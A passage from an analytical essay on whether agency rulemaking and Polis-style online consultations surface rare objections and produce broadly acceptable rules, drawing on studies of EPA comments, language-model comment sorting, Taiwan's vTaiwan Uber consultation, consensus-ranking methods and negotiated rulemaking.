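The audit can't show whether the EPA heeds a lone expert, because its comparison group combines 516 obligations that one to four commenters addressed with more than 11,000 that nobody mentioned. An unrevised obligation also doesn't prove that the agency ignored anyone, since officials may have had a good reason to keep it. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Fan and Yao cite, has the same problem. Love found that about two thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no responsive change to the text, but agencies surely had good reasons to reject some of those comments.

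Objections raised by only one or two people are common in rulemaking. In Spangher and colleagues' data, provisions that received any comments received a median of two. Officials who took a point seriously only when many people raised it would disregard a large share of the provision-level criticism they receive.

### Who can write an objection that an agency must answer

Agencies have to answer comments that are specific and supported by evidence, which some people can write much more easily than others. The law professor Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced participants gain influence this way, a problem she called "information capture" in a 2010 article. As Spangher and colleagues summarise her argument, companies and law firms make their points in the technical and legal terms that agencies must address, and so shape the information behind the rule.

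*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) argues that a rulemaking can become so technically complex, and so divided into small issues, that groups with less money can't realistically take part. Much of the negotiation may also happen before the agency publishes its proposal or after it issues the final rule, when the law does much less to ensure equal access.

The comments collected for DOCKET fit the first part of this argument. A language model gave each comment one main concern, with these results for five kinds of commenter (percentages; smaller categories left out):

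| Commenter | Economic | Legal | Safety | Scientific | Environmental | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 63 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| Law firms | 13 | 67 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Labour unions | 30 | 3 | 39 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Advocacy groups | 10 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 44 | 11 |
| Individuals | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 35 | 20 |

The groups' concerns differ partly because they comment on different rules. But their concerns also differed within the same rulemaking, by about 0.18 on a measure where 0 means identical, compared with 0.42 across different rulemakings.

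These figures confirm that industry and law firms concentrate on costs and legal authority, which agencies have to discuss. Spangher and colleagues say the figures confirm Wagner's theory at scale, but the table contains no response rates, so it doesn't show whether agencies answer those comments more often or more carefully. A fair test would compare agencies' replies to equally specific objections from companies and individuals.

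Individuals also offer technical knowledge, though the table could suggest otherwise. Spangher and colleagues classify nearly one in ten individual comments as technical, meaning that they, for example, address specific provisions or cite statutes. Individuals sent about 7.7 million comments, so up to 770,000 would be technical, including some copies, compared with 164,000 industry comments of every kind. (The paper also gives 30% as the technical share of all comments. That can't describe the full collection, because individuals wrote about 93% of it, and the total would be only about 16% even if every other comment were technical.) Officials looking for people like the engineer would find many, but would have to read about ten individual comments for each one.

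### How often a court checks

A court can set a rule aside if the agency ignored a significant comment, but only if somebody sues. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (Wagner, 2012) examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industry. Only 8% of them, about seven rules, reached a court judgment. Public-interest groups won nearly all the cases they brought, mostly by showing that the EPA had violated the statute. Winning often achieved little, because the EPA had not issued corrected versions of most of the rules the court struck down.

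The low number of cases does not show whether the other rules were sound. People don't sue over a rule they can live with. But Wagner found signs that more of the rules could have been challenged successfully, and she attributes the shortage of cases largely to public-interest groups' lack of money. The cases are only indirect evidence about unanswered comments, because courts decided most of them on the meaning of the statute rather than on disputed facts. They also concern only one programme under Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush.

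Even if nobody sues, officials who want to finish a rule may make concessions to whoever seems able to delay it in court. For most of the air-toxics rules, that meant industry, because no other group took part. Wagner therefore suggests that judicial review may on balance help the strongest party.

This weakens the engineer's position. She has a good legal argument if the agency ignores her, but a lawsuit would be expensive, and she may not have suffered the kind of injury that would let her bring one. The agency has more reason to worry if the same objection comes from a company that has to pay for the test, and a company might well object to paying for a useless one. If the flaw made the rule easier to satisfy, though, companies would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

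### Software that reads the comments

An agency has to find an objection before it can answer it. Removing duplicates makes this only somewhat easier. Spangher and colleagues merged the near-identical texts in a snapshot of 10.8 million comments and still had 7.9 million distinct texts. Some of those were probably form letters that people had reworded too much for the software to match, but staff would still have had millions of texts to sort.

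At least seven federal agencies now report using AI to help analyse comments, according to the same paper. The Department of Health and Human Services tried language models on comments about a 2024 proposal from its Office of Head Start, which runs a federal preschool programme. It then published guidance based on the pilot, centred on having a person review the models' work. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a government research centre, has tested AI tools for sorting comments on environmental reviews, and the consulting firm ICF offers agencies comment-analysis software.

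Human review is a sensible requirement, but a reviewer who checks only a sample of comments against their labels will catch frequent errors and probably miss rare ones.

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of model matters. They gave four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) 1,260 comments on a Department of Agriculture proposal about which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, the federal food assistance for people on low incomes. They asked each model whether the commenter supported the proposal and what the main argument was, and repeated this with five versions of the instructions to see whether the phrasing mattered.

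All four models were good at telling support from opposition, agreeing with the researchers' own labels on 93% to 96% of a sample of 150 comments. But they organised the arguments very differently. Mistral Medium found 137 themes on average and GPT-5.4 found 237. Even after the researchers merged labels with similar meanings, all four models gave the same theme to only 1.4% of the comments, and 78% of the comments received three or four different themes. Changing the model made more difference than changing the wording of the instructions.

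The researchers then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same set of comments. All four models assigned the same category to 30% of the comments, and they split across three or more categories for only 12%. Agreement was bound to rise with so few options, but the models were still unreliable. They matched the researchers' choice of category only 41% to 70% of the time, depending on the model. An agency that tested only whether its software could tell support from opposition could report more than 90% accuracy without noticing that the software had put about half the comments in the wrong category.

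A short label can omit the substance of an objection. A convenience store worker objected to a requirement to display a fixed number of units of each product at all times, because perishable food would spoil. Gemini labelled this comment "Inventory waste", which at least mentions the waste. GPT-5.4 labelled it "small store burden", and the other two models labelled it "small business impact". All of these descriptions are reasonable, but an official who read "small business impact" among several hundred similar entries would not learn that a particular clause might lead shops to throw food away.

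Models can also help a human reader notice more. In a smaller experiment with 40 comments, a person labelled each comment, looked at the models' labels and could then revise their own. The person changed 21 of the 40 labels, and nine of the new labels expressed a theme that neither the person nor any model had used in the first round. Only one person took part, so the result may not hold for other readers. The main results also come from a single proposal and fixed versions of four models, so newer models may sort comments differently.

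### Finding a rare objection

Najera and colleagues did not test whether the models preserved rare objections, but their results suggest several ways such objections could be lost. Suppose the engineer's comment was one of the 1,260. The experts based their categories on a random sample of 303 comments, so there was a 76% chance that the sample left hers out. Even if they had seen it, they probably would not have created a category for a single comment. The models would then have had to put it in a broader category, such as the burden of testing, along with comments from people who only thought the test was too expensive.

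The usual accuracy check would probably not reveal the problem. Her comment would have a 12% chance of being among the 150 the researchers labelled, and even then a mistake on it would lower the score by less than one percentage point.

Najera and colleagues recommend running several models and having a person read the comments on which they disagree. When the four models used the experts' categories, they assigned three or more different themes to each of 156 comments, which one person could read in a day or two. This would catch the engineer's objection if the models gave it different labels, but not if all four chose "testing costs", because models can easily agree on a vague label.

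People who send data or a long technical argument often put it in a separate file, so a program that reads only the comment box will tend to miss the most detailed submissions. Fan and Yao found that 57% of the comments sent to the EPA consisted only of an attachment. Unreadable attachments also weaken the research on response rates, because they made up many of the comments that Spangher and colleagues could not analyse.

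An agency could use software to sort comments by provision, then have the official responsible for each provision read every comment on it, including attachments. According to Spangher and colleagues, 95% of the provisions that attracted any comment had 36 or fewer distinct comments, and the most discussed had 284. Even a busy specialist could read that many. The software could still file the engineer's comment under the wrong provision, but the official would judge whether her point was important.

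## Whether cross-group agreement identifies a broadly acceptable rule

Polis is designed to find agreement, so it should be better at helping people find an acceptable rule than notice a technical flaw. But a finished conversation gives the organiser a list of statements rather than a rule. Suppose the organiser drafts a rule from the top statements and announces that every opinion group accepts it.

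That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The top statements must have majority support in each group, not just more support than the other statements. People who agreed with a statement must also want the clause drafted from it, and people who like each clause separately must like them together. The list must cover whatever each group cares about most. People must also still hold their views after hearing the arguments against them.

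The assumption about majorities can fail even when the ranking works as intended. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The second statement ranks higher if statements are ranked by their lowest approval in any group. It also ranks higher under Polis's method, which multiplies the groups' approval rates, giving 0.105 for the second statement and 0.08 for the first. Yet most people in each party don't approve of the second statement. An organiser can catch this by reading the approval figures alongside the ranking. The other assumptions are harder to check, and the best-known Polis conversation shows why.

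### The Uber conversation in Taiwan

In 2015, Taiwan's government was deciding what to do about UberX, a service in which drivers carried paying passengers in private cars. It consulted the public through vTaiwan, a process that combined Polis with meetings. The organisers invited taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and advertised on Facebook to reach men and women in different parts of the country. About 100 of the nearly 2,000 participants wrote close to 200 statements between them. Small and colleagues report that the organisers removed about half of these as unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, leaving 98, and that 1,238 participants cast enough votes to be included in the analysis.

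Polis found two groups, one in favour of Uber and similar apps and one opposed, a division that matches the map's horizontal axis. The vertical axis seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation and captured much less of the variance (6.2% against 22%). Small and colleagues say this is because most people supported regulation.

Both groups agreed that safety was important, that drivers should have liability insurance and that regulation should be fair. They also agreed that ride-sharing could reduce waste and provide flexible work, and that taxi quality was inconsistent. One statement called on the government to improve the taxi industry until its drivers and passengers had the same quality of service as Uber's. It had 95% support across the groups, according to an article by Paula Berman quoted in the process notes *from vTaiwan How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

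Some of this agreement disappeared when the statements became more precise. Both groups wanted fair regulation, but they disagreed about whether Uber was already regulated enough.

On 27 August 2015, officials, academics, Uber and taxi companies discussed the results at a live-streamed meeting. The presenter went through six joint recommendations and admitted that some contradicted each other, according to a transcript on archive.tw (2015). The discussion that followed shows how much a drafter could have learned from the main points of agreement.

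| Point of agreement | What it settled | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance | Drivers must have it | Which policy pays, and where a passenger can claim |
| Tax | Uber must pay in a way the public finds convincing | How much of its income Taiwan can tax |
| Better taxis | The government should raise standards | Whether taxis may charge more for better service |
| Fair regulation | Very little | Whether Uber should follow the taxi rules or get new ones |

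The agreement on insurance was specific enough for people to check whether Uber complied. Uber's representatives told the meeting that passengers had NT$20 million of protection, and another participant asked which company provided it. The representatives replied that the driver's own policy would pay first and an international policy would cover any shortfall, but they didn't name the insurer. When the participant persisted, Uber's lawyer eventually promised to send the policy to a minister's office. A representative of Taiwan Taxi, a large taxi company, pointed out that all its cars carried passenger liability insurance.

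"Fair regulation" had no such effect, because everyone at the meeting could claim to support it. Uber's representatives said that 80% to 90% of participants hoped for new rules. They argued that the existing rules, which required a rental company to have NT$5 million in capital and ten new vehicles, didn't suit people who shared their own cars. An official from the transport ministry saw no need for new rules, saying that other countries were now moving towards taxi rules like Taiwan's and that anyone could still join the industry. For Taiwan Taxi, fairness meant an equal start. Its drivers had to charge by the meter while Uber could raise prices at busy times, and the company said it would happily compete if the government let it raise prices too.

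The parties did make some progress. Uber agreed to encourage its drivers to get professional licences and register as taxi operators, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*. Audrey Tang, who helped moderate the meeting and later became Taiwan's digital minister, recalls that the taxi company offered to launch a new class of taxi if the government allowed surge pricing, and that the transport minister accepted the offer. The association of independent taxi drivers still objected to Uber's 20% share of each fare.

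Tang also describes two points that the participants ratified. The first was that private cars dispatched through an app should be legal and need not be painted yellow, but only yellow taxis should pick up passengers on the street. This is close to a clause a legislator could adopt, and it gives Uber access to the market while reserving part of it for taxis. The second was that the government should support similar platforms run by cooperatives in areas with few taxis, but the group couldn't choose between paying for research and offering tax incentives.

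The dispute continued. Tang later said that UberX "did not yet meet these promises" on tax, registration and insurance. In 2017 Uber restarted in Taiwan under an agreement with the ministry, this time working with rental-car companies. In February 2019 the ministry proposed changes to the rental-car rules. In a statement titled *Service Continues*, Uber complained that the ministry had excluded drivers, rental firms, consumers and platforms from the consultation. It also rejected the suggestion that it become a taxi dispatcher, saying it had "no plans to become a taxi operator". This is only Uber's account, and the ministry may well have seen the consultation differently. But nearly four years after both opinion groups had agreed that regulation should be fair, Uber and the government were still arguing about which rules applied to the company.

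The votes helped by putting insurance and tax on the agenda, where Uber could not easily avoid them. However, the terms closest to a workable rule, such as the street-pickup restriction and the exchange of surge pricing for a new class of taxi, seem to have come at least as much from bargaining as from the ranking.

### Why vague statements rank high

General statements such as "regulation should be fair" have an advantage in any consensus ranking because people who want different rules can all agree with them. A clause that specifies one of those rules loses the support of everyone who wanted another.

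The imaginary conversation about chatbot warnings had a group of 80 who mostly wanted strict rules and a group of 20 who mostly didn't. Suppose 76 of the 80 and 19 of the 20 agree that "Chatbots should give people sensible warnings about medical advice." The group-aware consensus score is 77/82 × 20/22 = 0.85. Statement X, which required a warning in every answer, scored 0.21, and Statement Y, which required one warning per conversation, scored 0.47. The new statement ranks highest, but it gives the drafter the least information about which rule to write, because X and Y are both ways of giving sensible warnings.

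Small and colleagues take a more favourable view of the statements that did well in the Uber conversation, crediting them with "thoughtful nuance". That seems fair for the statement about taxi quality, which asked for the better service that Uber's supporters wanted without asking taxi drivers to accept Uber's terms. Somebody had to think of that wording. Agreement on a general aim can also exclude some rules. For example, no one could have claimed that the conversation supported a ride-sharing law that didn't require insurance. But the drafter still has to put the specific versions to a vote, because support for the aim won't show which version people want.

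### Agreement on issues that matter

A statement can also be precise, popular and unimportant. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Historically most progress on AI has been made in academia". Everyone in a debate about AI might accept this, because nobody is arguing about it. Agreement on whether companies should release their models openly would be more useful. Blair and colleagues therefore look for a range of opinions that has high approval and that people in the debate often write about.

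Their model places all the statements on a line, for instance from rapid AI development at one end to strict precaution at the other. It assumes that each person approves of one unbroken stretch of the line. If k out of n people approve of a statement, its net agreement is

k − (n − k) = 2k − n

The algorithm chooses the stretch with the highest total net agreement. A subject with many statements adds more terms to the total, so it has more influence on the choice.

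Suppose 100 people vote on five statements, whose net agreement from left to right is −20, +30, −10, +40 and −50. The stretch with the highest total, 60, runs from the second statement to the fourth. It includes the third statement, which 55 of the 100 people reject, because a continuous stretch without it would also have to exclude either the second or the fourth. A drafter who treated the whole stretch as common ground would include a clause that most people oppose. The calculation also ignores opinion groups, so a large majority can outvote a small group on every statement.

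Blair and colleagues prove how many statements are enough to find a stretch almost as good as the best one:

m ≥ (32n² / ε²) × [2 ln(32en / ε) + ln(12e) + ln(1/δ)]

Here m is the number of statements, ε is the permitted error in estimating net agreement, and δ is the permitted chance of a larger error. For 100 people, an error of 10 on a scale from −100 to 100 and a 1% chance of a larger error, the formula gives about 69,000 statements. The largest conversation that the Computational Democracy Project lists had 1,000 statements.

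In simulations with invented voters, far fewer statements than the formula requires were usually enough. Asking only some of the people about each statement saved votes but quickly made the results worse. Choosing each person's questions based on their earlier answers worked much better. To find the two ends of the stretch of statements each person accepted, the software repeatedly asked about a statement halfway between one they accepted and the limit of the search. With 100,000 statements, it needed only slightly more than 30 questions per person, about half as many as the votes a typical participant cast in the German conversation.

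This saving depends on the statements each person accepts forming an unbroken stretch. If someone accepts a moderate statement and rejects a stricter one, the software treats them as rejecting everything stricter still. Real opinions are unlikely to be so orderly. The main axis of the Uber map captured only 22% of the variance, so a single line would have predicted many of those votes badly. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test the method on data from platforms such as Polis.

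### When people like every clause but reject the rule

Suppose the organiser avoids vague and trivial statements and ends up with ten specific provisions for the chatbot rule. In each opinion group, one tenth of the members reject the first provision, a different tenth reject the second, and so on. Each person would oppose the whole rule because of the one provision they reject.

Nobody accepts the rule, even though each of its provisions has 90% support in both groups. Each provision's group-aware consensus score is 73/82 × 19/22 = 0.77, well above the 0.53 of Statement V, which ranked first among the four specific statements compared earlier.

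If each of n provisions is rejected by a share r of a group, at most nr of the group rejects at least one, so at least 1 − nr supports them all. When 10% reject each of ten provisions, it is possible that nobody supports all ten. When 5% reject each, at least half the group supports all ten, and when 1% reject each, at least 90% does.

The example is the worst case, because each provision has different opponents. If the same tenth of the group rejected all ten provisions, the other 90% would accept the rule. If objections to different provisions were unrelated, about 35% would support all ten (0.9¹⁰), well short of a majority.

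In *The Paradox of Multiple Elections* (1998), Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and William Zwicker showed that when people vote on proposals one at a time, the winning combination can be one that no voter chose.

Research on judgement aggregation, which studies how groups combine yes-or-no answers to connected questions, also shows that majority answers can contradict each other. Suppose three officials discuss the chatbot test. Ana wants to replace it because she thinks that it misses long conversations and that any test with this gap needs replacing. Ben agrees that the test has the gap but doesn't think the gap is a reason to replace it. Chen thinks a test with the gap would need replacing but doesn't believe this one has it. A majority therefore wants to keep the test, even though a majority also accepts each of Ana's reasons for replacing it. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved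 that no method that treats all voters alike and all questions alike can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers for every combination of opinions.

High support for each provision reduces the risk that the provisions contradict each other. If more than 90% of a group supports each of ten provisions, fewer than 10% withhold support from any one of them, so at least one person must support all ten. The provisions can then contradict each other only if that person's own votes do. But there may be only one such person, so a rule that combines all ten provisions may not be broadly acceptable.

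Polis lets organisers export individual votes, but missing votes usually make it impossible to count the people who agreed with all ten provisions. If each person votes on 60 of 1,000 statements, chosen uniformly at random, the chance that a given person has voted on all of a particular ten is less than one in a trillion.

Predicting the missing votes would not help much. Remesh, a platform where people write opinions and vote on a few of each other's, already does this, with a reported accuracy of 75% to 80%, according to Revel and Pénigaud. If each prediction is 80% accurate and the errors are unrelated, the software would predict all ten of a person's votes correctly only about 11% of the time. Such predictions may be good enough for estimating how many people like one statement, because some of the errors cancel out, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a particular person would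 accept a ten-part rule.

Even if every participant voted on every statement, the votes wouldn't show which objections would lead people to reject the rule. Most people accept laws that contain a clause or two they dislike, so the number who support every clause may be far lower than the number who would accept the rule as a whole.

Conversely, people sometimes accept a rule because it combines clauses they wouldn't accept separately. The taxi company in Taiwan offered a new class of taxi on condition that the government allowed surge pricing. Passengers who dislike surge pricing might vote against it on its own but accept it in return for better taxis. Polis organisers normally split two-part statements, which would remove the condition. An organiser who drafts a rule only from the highest-ranked statements could therefore miss a compromise that both groups would have accepted. To find out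 whether both groups would accept a rule, somebody has to write it in full and ask members of each.

### Consensus and proportional representation

A consensus list can also leave out what a minority cares about most, because a statement that only one group supports gets a low score. In *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2023), Daniel Halpern and colleagues compared choosing a few statements to electing a committee, with the statements as candidates. A committee can consist of candidates nearly everyone finds tolerable, or it can include a representative for each sizeable minority.

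A common minimum standard for the second approach is *justified representation*. If n people vote and the list has room for k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement must include someone who approves of a statement on the list. With 100 people and five places, this applies to any 20 people who approve of the same statement.

Justified representation offers only weak protection. In the chatbot conversation, 37 people agreed that they had stopped reading warnings because there were so many, but that statement had a group-aware consensus score of only 0.21. Justified representation doesn't require the list to include it, as long as at least one of the 37 approves of another statement on the list.

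Halpern and colleagues studied how to meet such standards when people vote on only a small share of the statements. They proved that an algorithm that fixes in advance who will vote on what needs an impractical number of votes. Their own algorithm uses the votes already cast to choose promising statements for the next participant. Polis's routing also uses earlier votes, but it isn't designed to guarantee minorities a place on the final list.

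*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) tested different methods of selecting opinions on Remesh conversations in which representative samples of Americans answered six questions about protests, such as what makes a protest appropriate. Each question had between 105 and 307 participants and a similar number of written opinions. The study used Remesh's predictions for missing votes and counted a predicted probability above 0.5 as approval.

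They measured five things:

- the share of participants who approved of none of the selected opinions
- the same share within each political group, taking the median across groups
- *consensus*, meaning the lowest approval in any political group for the selected opinion that did best on this measure
- the *coverage gap*, which is how far the votes on the most neglected opinion differed from those on the nearest selected one
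- *redundancy*, the share of selected opinions that repeated others.

The table shows how the main methods did on the two questions that the researchers classed as controversial. They used that label because five randomly chosen opinions left more than 20% of participants with none they approved of.

| Method | What it selects | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The opinions with the most approvals | Usually the worst coverage, and no better than random selection at representing people |
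| Bridging | The opinions with the highest minimum approval across political groups | The highest consensus, but usually weaker representation than the justified-representation methods |
| Diversity | Opinions spread across the whole range | The best coverage and least redundancy |
| Justified representation | Opinions that cover large groups not yet represented | Large gains in representation from the first few selections |
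| DiverseBJR | Opinions that each stand for an equal share of participants, with few near-duplicates | The best representation with two or three selections |

The researchers' own method, DiverseBJR, is meant to correct a weakness of ordinary justified representation. Earlier research that Hafid and colleagues cite found that one or two popular opinions out of eight can often satisfy it. With 100 people and five places, DiverseBJR picks the opinion with the most support, assigns 20 of its supporters to it, and then picks the opinion with the most support among the remaining 80. When two opinions tie, it picks the more distinctive one.

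No method did best on every measure. The methods based on justified representation reached about the same consensus as Engagement and less than Bridging, so an organiser who wants to represent minorities usually has to accept a list with less agreement across the groups.

The evidence for this ranking is fairly limited. The main comparison uses only two questions, one of which had just 105 participants. DiverseBJR also uses a very loose definition of similarity, treating opinions as similar even if up to 80% of participants voted differently on them. Repeating the tests on complete votes from 174 five-person groups in a British study gave similar results, but those data didn't include political affiliation, so they couldn't be used to test Bridging or measure consensus again. The version of Bridging tested also differs from Polis, because it uses participants' self-chosen political labels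 and takes the minimum approval instead of multiplying.

The main measure of representation is also much less demanding than acceptance. It counts a person as represented if they approve of one selected opinion, even if they detest all the others. A drafter who turned a representative list straight into a rule could easily produce one that every group rejected. Such a list is more useful before drafting starts, because it shows what each sizeable minority will look for in the rule, which a consensus list may leave out entirely.

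### Whether the votes would survive an argument

People vote on Polis without having to defend their choice or answer an objection, a process Revel and Pénigaud call "minimally reflective". They argue that people's preferences depend partly on how and when they are asked, so no method can simply record what the public wants. In their view, organisers should use the results as a compass to see which directions are possible, and governments should not treat them as binding decisions. A controversial rule leads to public debate, and people may change their minds about whether it is acceptable when they hear new reasons.

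In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) measured how opinions changed in two large online events run with Meta, the owner of Facebook. The 2022 event was about safety in virtual worlds and had 6,342 participants in 32 countries. The 2023 event was about generative AI and had 1,529 participants. Participants read balanced briefings, talked in small groups and put questions to experts. They rated their opinions from 0 to 10 in surveys before and after the event. The organisers randomly assigned people either to take part or to join a control group that only answered the two surveys. The control groups had 6,101 people in 2022 and 1,094 in 2023.

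Goyal and colleagues checked whether, in each pair of survey respondents, the one who was more favourable to a proposal in the first survey was still more favourable in the second. In 2022, for the typical question, about 38% of pairs changed order among people who took part in the event, compared with about 35% among people who didn't. In 2023 the figures were about 34% and 31%. These percentages are calculated from the rank correlations the researchers report. The difference between the two groups was small, but it appeared on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023.

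Most of the reordering therefore happened without any discussion. Some of it is surely noise, since a person who answers 6 one week may answer 7 the next. Polis votes might be steadier, because somebody who moves from 7 to 9 would probably click "agree" both times. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out and leave a group's total support unchanged. The study is thus better evidence against relying on one person's vote than against relying on a group's percentage.

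The changes in disagreement are more worrying for an organiser who has found a consensus. In 2022, participants' opinions became more spread out on 28 of the 71 questions, compared with two in the control group. In 2023, participants mostly moved closer together, and disagreement grew on only four of 44 questions. Discussion can evidently strengthen agreement on one subject and weaken it on another, and the first round of votes doesn't show which will happen.

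A third event, held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, offers some evidence about what changes people's opinions. A language model rated 6,232 remarks from 116 small groups for support for a proposal, use of examples or anecdotes, and novelty. In groups whose average remark was one point more supportive on a scale from 0 to 2, average opinion moved 1.6 points further in favour on the 0-to-10 scale. The link was stronger in groups whose speakers backed up their points, while new information made no clear difference. Even participants who said nothing on the subject shifted by 1.2 points. This event had no control group, and people may have spoken in favour of a proposal because the briefing had already persuaded them, so the figures don't prove that the remarks caused the change.

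A Polis organiser could test a consensus before anyone drafts a rule from it. A random half of the participants would read the best arguments for and against each leading statement and then vote again, while the other half would vote again without reading anything. If support in one opinion group fell only among the readers, the agreement would be unlikely to last once public debate began.

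## Whether agency rulemaking produces broadly acceptable rules

Agency rulemaking produces a complete rule, while a Polis organiser ends up only with popular statements. The rule must be lawful and the agency must justify it from the record, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the agency to like it. Some scholars nevertheless think the procedure gives a rule democratic standing. Mendelson describes their view that a decision becomes "essentially self-legitimating" when an agency proposes it openly and takes comments.

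### Acceptance by courts, organisations and the public

Courts, organisations and the public can each accept a rule while the others reject it. A court accepts a rule if it finds the rule lawful and properly explained. An organisation accepts it by not fighting it, perhaps only because a lawsuit would cost too much. The public accepts it if most members of each major opinion group would put up with it.

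The Coast Guard's plan for live-fire practice on the Great Lakes failed because the public didn't accept it. Officials could have been right about the danger from stray bullets and still misjudged what people around the lakes would tolerate. Mendelson's statement to the Administrative Conference of the United States describes the episode in only a few lines, so it doesn't show whether earlier consultation would have produced an acceptable plan or just ended the effort sooner.

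Officials sometimes cite comments as evidence of public acceptance. In 2015 the head of the EPA, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on a rule defining which waters federal law protects, and that 87.1% of them supported it. About 90% of the comments came from organised campaigns, mostly run by environmental groups such as the Sierra Club. The 87.1% figure therefore depends heavily on how many people those groups reached.

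### Whether large campaigns get what they ask for

If agencies used comments to find out what the public would accept, one might expect bigger campaigns to get more of what they asked for. *Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, looked for this pattern in 22 EPA rules. The agency proposed the rules in 2012 or later and finished them by the end of the Obama administration. Each was important enough for White House review and had attracted at least one mass comment campaign.

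The 22 rules drew 1,049 campaigns, 363 of them about one climate rule, the Clean Power Plan. Half of the campaigns had 285 letters or fewer. The EPA sets no minimum size for a campaign, Steven Balla told Federal News Network. For comparison, the researchers randomly chose up to 20 comments per rule that companies and other organisations had sent in their own names, 417 in total.

The researchers compared each proposed rule with the final version on five points:

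- how many companies or facilities it covered
- how many activities or substances it covered
- how strict the limits were
- when people had to comply
- what they had to monitor and report.

They recorded whether each point had become stricter, become looser or stayed the same, and compared this with what the comments had requested. Counting each campaign once, 19% of comments matched the outcome on every point and 54% matched on none. The average match was 42% for organisations' own comments and 26% for campaigns. The correlation between the number of letters in a campaign and its match with the final rule was 0.01, which is practically zero.

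The type of sponsor mattered more. Campaigns run by industry matched the outcome on 39% of points on average, compared with 16% for those run by environmental groups, unions and other supporters of strict rules. Balla and colleagues had expected the opposite under President Obama. Supporters of strict rules ran 68% of the campaigns, while regulated businesses sent 81% of the organisations' own comments. When the researchers accounted for the sponsor's side, the difference between campaigns and other comments was no longer statistically significant.

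The scoring also puts campaigns at a disadvantage. Most form letters are too general to score on all five points, so the researchers recorded one overall request, such as "make it stricter", and compared it with each of the first three points. But all except three rules became stricter in some ways and looser in others. If a final rule covered more factories but relaxed the limits, a campaign for a stricter rule could match only one of those changes, while a company that had asked for both could match both.

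A low match between the comments' requests and the final rule also doesn't mean that people rejected the rule. Among the comments that mentioned deadlines, 67% of campaigns requested earlier ones and 66% of organisations' own comments requested later ones, so the EPA couldn't have satisfied both. A compromise that both sides could accept might match neither side's request. The study is good evidence that the EPA didn't decide by counting comments, but it can't show how many people found the final rules acceptable.

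Some campaigns seem to have succeeded. Balla and colleagues cite case studies of organic food standards, the national do-not-call registry and the 2014 proposal to let internet providers sell faster access. But these cases attracted unusual attention. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center counted campaigns on only 32 of 115 EPA rules between 2012 and 2016.

### A form letter as an "agree" vote

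In *Comments on Rulemaking vs. Democracy*, Garbow and McDermott (2014), then senior lawyers at the EPA, defend form letters as a legitimate way to take part. They were answering an article that urged agencies to resist "cheap and easy" participation. They argue that signing an organisation's letter is a "proxy" vote, much like clicking "agree" on a website. The signer may lack the time to study a long technical proposal but trust the organisation's analysis and share its aims.

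Garbow and McDermott accept that a million signatures on an organisation's comment don't make its analysis more accurate, and they don't want a majority of letters to decide the rule. They argue that the signatures show how widely people value the organisation's position. The number of letters can also give an agency a "wake-up call" if it thought only a few specialists cared. For example, the EPA received three million comments in favour of reducing carbon pollution and tens of thousands about nutrient pollution in Florida's waters.

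Relying on a trusted group is reasonable, as people do when they vote for a party without reading its manifesto. Comparing a form letter to an "agree" button is less convincing, because the letter's sponsor gives people no way to register disagreement.

The proxy also covers only what the letter asks for. Suppose 50,000 people sign a letter asking for a warning in every medical answer a chatbot gives, and the agency decides on one warning per conversation. Some signers would be content with that and others furious, but the agency couldn't tell from the signatures who was who. The organisation they trusted could perhaps answer for them if the agency brought it into a negotiation with the companies.

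### How negotiated rulemaking works

Some agencies began using such negotiations in 1983, and Congress established a formal procedure for them in the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990. Congress and the White House have encouraged them but usually not required them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*.

*Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) describes how agencies negotiate rules. The agency announces that it intends to negotiate and sets up a committee of its own staff and people from regulated companies, trade associations, citizens' groups and other affected organisations. The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a proposed rule.

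The act defines consensus as unanimous agreement, or any lesser level of agreement that the committee unanimously chooses. A committee of 15 could decide that 13 votes are enough, but only if all 15 first accept that threshold. If the committee reaches consensus, the agency typically publishes the result as its proposed rule. It must then take comments from everyone else and explain its final decision, as it would for any other rule. Courts cannot give a negotiated rule extra deference.

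A dispute over air pollution at the Grand Canyon shows what bargaining can achieve. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a coal-fired power plant in Arizona cut its sulphur emissions by 70%, measured over 30-day periods, at an estimated cost of $2 billion. Environmental groups wanted a 90% cut measured over three-hour periods. After two months of talks, they and the plant's owners agreed on 90% measured over a full year. The environmental groups got the larger cut, and the longer period gave the plant more freedom to have bad days. (The EPA held these talks outside the formal procedure, after it had already published a proposal.)

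As with surge pricing in Taiwan, each side accepted a term it disliked to get one it wanted, so a vote on separate statements would probably not have produced this deal.

Formal negotiation was still rare when Coglianese studied it. By the end of 1996, federal agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings. They had finished 35, abandoned 13 before consensus could develop, and still had 19 pending. The 35 finished rules made up less than 0.1 percent of all final rules since 1983.

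### Whether negotiation saves time and prevents lawsuits

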